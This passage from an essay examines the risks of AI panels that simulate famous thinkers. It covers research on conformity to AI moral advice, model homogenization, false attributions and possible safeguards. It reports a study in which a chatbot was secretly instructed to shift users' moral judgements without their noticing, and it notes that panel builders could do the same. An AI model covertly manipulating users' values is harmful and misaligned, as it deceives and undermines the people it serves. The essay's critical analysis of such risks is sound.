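*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* reaches a different conclusion about the effect of giving reasons. Its 165 participants judged 18 dilemmas, most of them with advice that went against what people usually answer. The paper reports that a supposed AI, which was a recorded synthetic voice, influenced people about as much as a unanimous human group when it added a sentence or two of justification, and less when it gave only answers. However, the paper measures how far people's answers were from those of a control group that received no advice, and treats a smaller distance as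 greater conformity. Since the advice usually contradicted the control group's answers, conformity should increase that distance, which makes the comparison hard to rely on.

The same experiment compared what participants said aloud with what they wrote on private forms. The two differed for 56 per cent of answers in the human group, but for only 2.6 per cent with the AI that gave reasons. The researchers conclude that the AI's reasons changed people's minds, while the group mostly changed what they were willing to say. A simpler explanation is that people feel no need to hide their opinions from a machine. The difference was smallest, at 0.8 per cent, with the AI that gave no reasons, which the researchers themselves say had little influence.

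Changes in users' moral views can also last. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed some moral scenarios with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements, and other scenarios with a control chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter or more lenient, as instructed, with effects of 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later the effects were larger (1.0 to 2.1). Participants hadn't noticed the attempt to persuade them, and they rated the two chatbots as equally convincing. The experiment was small, and the effects did not extend to participants' views on punishment. Still, a panel's builder could give its members similar instructions, and users might not notice.

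None of this shows that people defer to machines in particular. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets, the median judgement moved one point on a five-point scale towards the adviser's recommendation, with no significant difference between human and robot advisers. Many people are initially reluctant to take ethical advice from AI. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) showed 642 people dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times advice column. Before seeing any advice, 72.6 per cent preferred to hear from a human expert. Some then read replies from both the columnist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, and GPT-4, which had one of his replies as a model for its style. Of these readers, 53.2 per cent preferred Appiah's reply when the replies were labelled and 46.3 per cent when they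 were not. People may not act on the reply they prefer, but those who prefer an AI's advice after reading it may be judging its quality rather than deferring to it.

Volkman and Gabriels worried that a moral oracle would have no track record, and without one people may not learn to distrust a bad adviser. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant with a record of helpful answers was more persuasive than one with a bad record, but only when people received feedback on the earlier questions. On the final question, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer, and people agreed with it 29 per cent of the time, despite initially being 95 per cent sure of their own answers on average. A panel that gives bad advice about lying or inheritance may therefore never lose its influence.

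### What a famous name adds

The names attached to a panel's advice may matter little when people can judge the words for themselves. In *Did Einstein Really Say that?*, Acerbi and Tehrani (2018) randomly assigned famous and unknown authors to inspirational quotations and asked people which quotations they preferred. The famous names had no detectable effect. People mostly chose the quotations that others had liked when no author was shown. The quotations were single sentences on subjects such as love, money and science, and the researchers left out controversial figures such as Marx, whose name might well put some readers off.

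A famous name seems to affect how people judge meaningless statements more than meaningful ones. *Who said it?* (2020) reports that a famous author's name made randomly assembled buzzwords seem more profound, but had no consistent effect on meaningful quotations. In *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues tested 10,195 people in 24 countries and found that they rated meaningless statements as more credible when the source was a scientist rather than a spiritual guru. If panels work the same way, a famous name will add the most credibility to answers that are too vague or obscure for the user to assess.

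A persona's human name might also make its advice seem less like a machine's. In *A moral Turing test*, people agreed more with moral justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them. A simulated Kant could gain some of this extra agreement from users who half forget that a program writes its answers. Showing users the answers before the names would reduce this risk. 0xNyk's council already hides its members' names from one another, and it could hide them from users too.

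### Many users, few models

A person who suspects that a panel is slanted can read something else, but the slant is harder to notice when many people consult the same few models. Suppose ten hospitals each run their own ventilator panel using the same model, and all ten panels recommend breaking ties by lottery. A health minister might mistake this for ten institutions independently reaching the same conclusion.

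The study by Peter and colleagues shows what such a model might leave out. They asked eight families of open models 64 versions of a question about climate solutions, 50 times each, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. Post-training made renewable energy and energy efficiency more common in the answers, and social and political approaches and alternative economic systems less common. On poverty and homelessness, universal basic income and retraining became more common, while landlord and pension reform became less common. Asking commercial models to brainstorm before answering restored some variety, and a model built for climate questions kept more of it.

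These results don't show how narrow a panel would be. The questions involved no personas or retrieved documents, and the commercial models were the cheaper versions. Many prompts also asked for the best solution in a single sentence, which encourages a model to repeat the same answer. The baseline was the same models before post-training, not the range of opinions people hold. Peter and colleagues accept that some narrowing is desirable, because post-training also removes harmful answers, but point out that someone then has to decide which views are valuable.

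Personas might restore some of the missing views. A simulated Marx would surely bring up alternative economic systems, but only if someone included him on the panel. In *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026) doubt that personas are enough, because personas often reproduce outsiders' stereotypes. In one example, a model playing a person with impaired vision began an answer about immigration by saying it could not visually observe the US–Mexican border. They also cite experiments in which people who used ChatGPT produced more detailed but more similar ideas. A tool can therefore help each user while making users' ideas less varied overall. Their article is an opinion piece, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet followed users long enough to measure lasting effects on how people think.

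The consensus of a panel that mixes humans and AI agents may represent its human members poorly. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people agreed less with their group's final description as the proportion of AI agents rose, while the agents' wording moved closer to the group's norm. The groups were agreeing on descriptions, so the effect may not carry over to moral questions.

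### Duties to the dead and to readers

Wales could draw on years of knowing her brother when she decided what he might have wanted. Nobody alive knew Kant, and he left no instructions about being simulated. The law gives builders little guidance. O'Grady reports that at the Harvard event, the legal scholar Leah Plunkett called the use of a dead person's digital material "deeply unsettled terrain". Builders can ask living thinkers for permission, though consent doesn't make a persona accurate. People disagree about whether misrepresenting the dead can wrong them, but the duty to readers is easier to defend because readers may act on what they read.

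Museums have begun to discuss what this duty involves. Hardaker (2026), in *When Historical Figures Speak Again, Stewardship Cannot End at Launch*, argues that a museum needs named people to look after a simulated figure for as long as it is in use. Visitors can ask a conversational figure almost anything, and its answers may include invented memories or opinions, whereas a recorded actor can say only what someone has approved. Hardaker recommends distinguishing what is known about the person from what others have attributed to them and what remains uncertain. Hardaker also asks how much weight an estate's preferred interpretation should have, since an estate may want a flattering portrait.

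The article is sponsored content from Ailias AI, which supplies such figures to museums and so has an interest in persuading them that the risks are manageable, and perhaps in selling them continuing support. The case for continuing review is still sound, because Ricaud and Galushko found that the same character can behave quite differently on another model. A persona that specialists have approved may therefore change when the developer updates the model. Whoever is responsible for it should keep a set of test questions, repeat them after every update and publish any corrections.

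A simulated sentence is much harder to correct once someone has copied it out of the program. People often credit Einstein with defining insanity as repeating the same action and expecting a different result. Acerbi and Tehrani note that the earliest exact match is in a Narcotics Anonymous pamphlet from 1981, some 25 years after his death. Personas could produce more of these false quotations. A user might post a sentence from a simulated Mill without saying where it came from, and a program such as K-Dense's *mimeo* could then use it to build another simulated Mill. To prevent this, a panel could format genuine quotations differently from its own prose, give an edition and page for each, and attach the word "simulated" to any text that users copy.

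Human interpretation of past thinkers raises similar concerns, though. Scholars speak for the dead whenever they write that Kant would have rejected some modern practice, and as Hardaker points out, museums have always interpreted people who can't speak for themselves. Teachers choose which thinkers go on a reading list, often without explaining why. A clearly labelled persona that links each claim to a passage may be easier to check than a lecture. But scholars sign their interpretations, and colleagues can hold them to account. A persona that says "I" hides the interpreter, so its builder should name the person responsible for the interpretation.

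### Matching safeguards to errors

A single disclaimer can't prevent all four mistakes. K-Dense tells users not to attribute Pantheon's replies to the real people, but that warning doesn't help users judge the consensus printed below the replies.

| Error | Useful safeguards | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a persona's answer for the thinker's view | Mark each claim as recorded, interpreted or guessed, link it to a passage, and name someone who handles corrections | The passage may support several readings |
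| Taking agreement for independent confirmation | Ask the same model without personas, then ask other companies' models | Those models learned from much of the same text |
| Taking a vote for a justification | Replace the count with the reasons and the facts each depends on | Users can still count for themselves |
| Forgetting that someone chose the members | State who chose them and why, list who nearly made it, and rerun the panel with substitutes | The list of candidates is also somebody's choice |

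Most of these safeguards are easy to adopt, apart from specialist review of the labels and passages. Removing the vote count may meet the most resistance, since a clear result is much of a panel's appeal. An institution that wants to keep the count could require its own committee to justify the decision without mentioning the panel. If a hospital committee can justify its ventilator rule only by saying that four of six personas preferred it, the committee isn't ready to adopt the rule.
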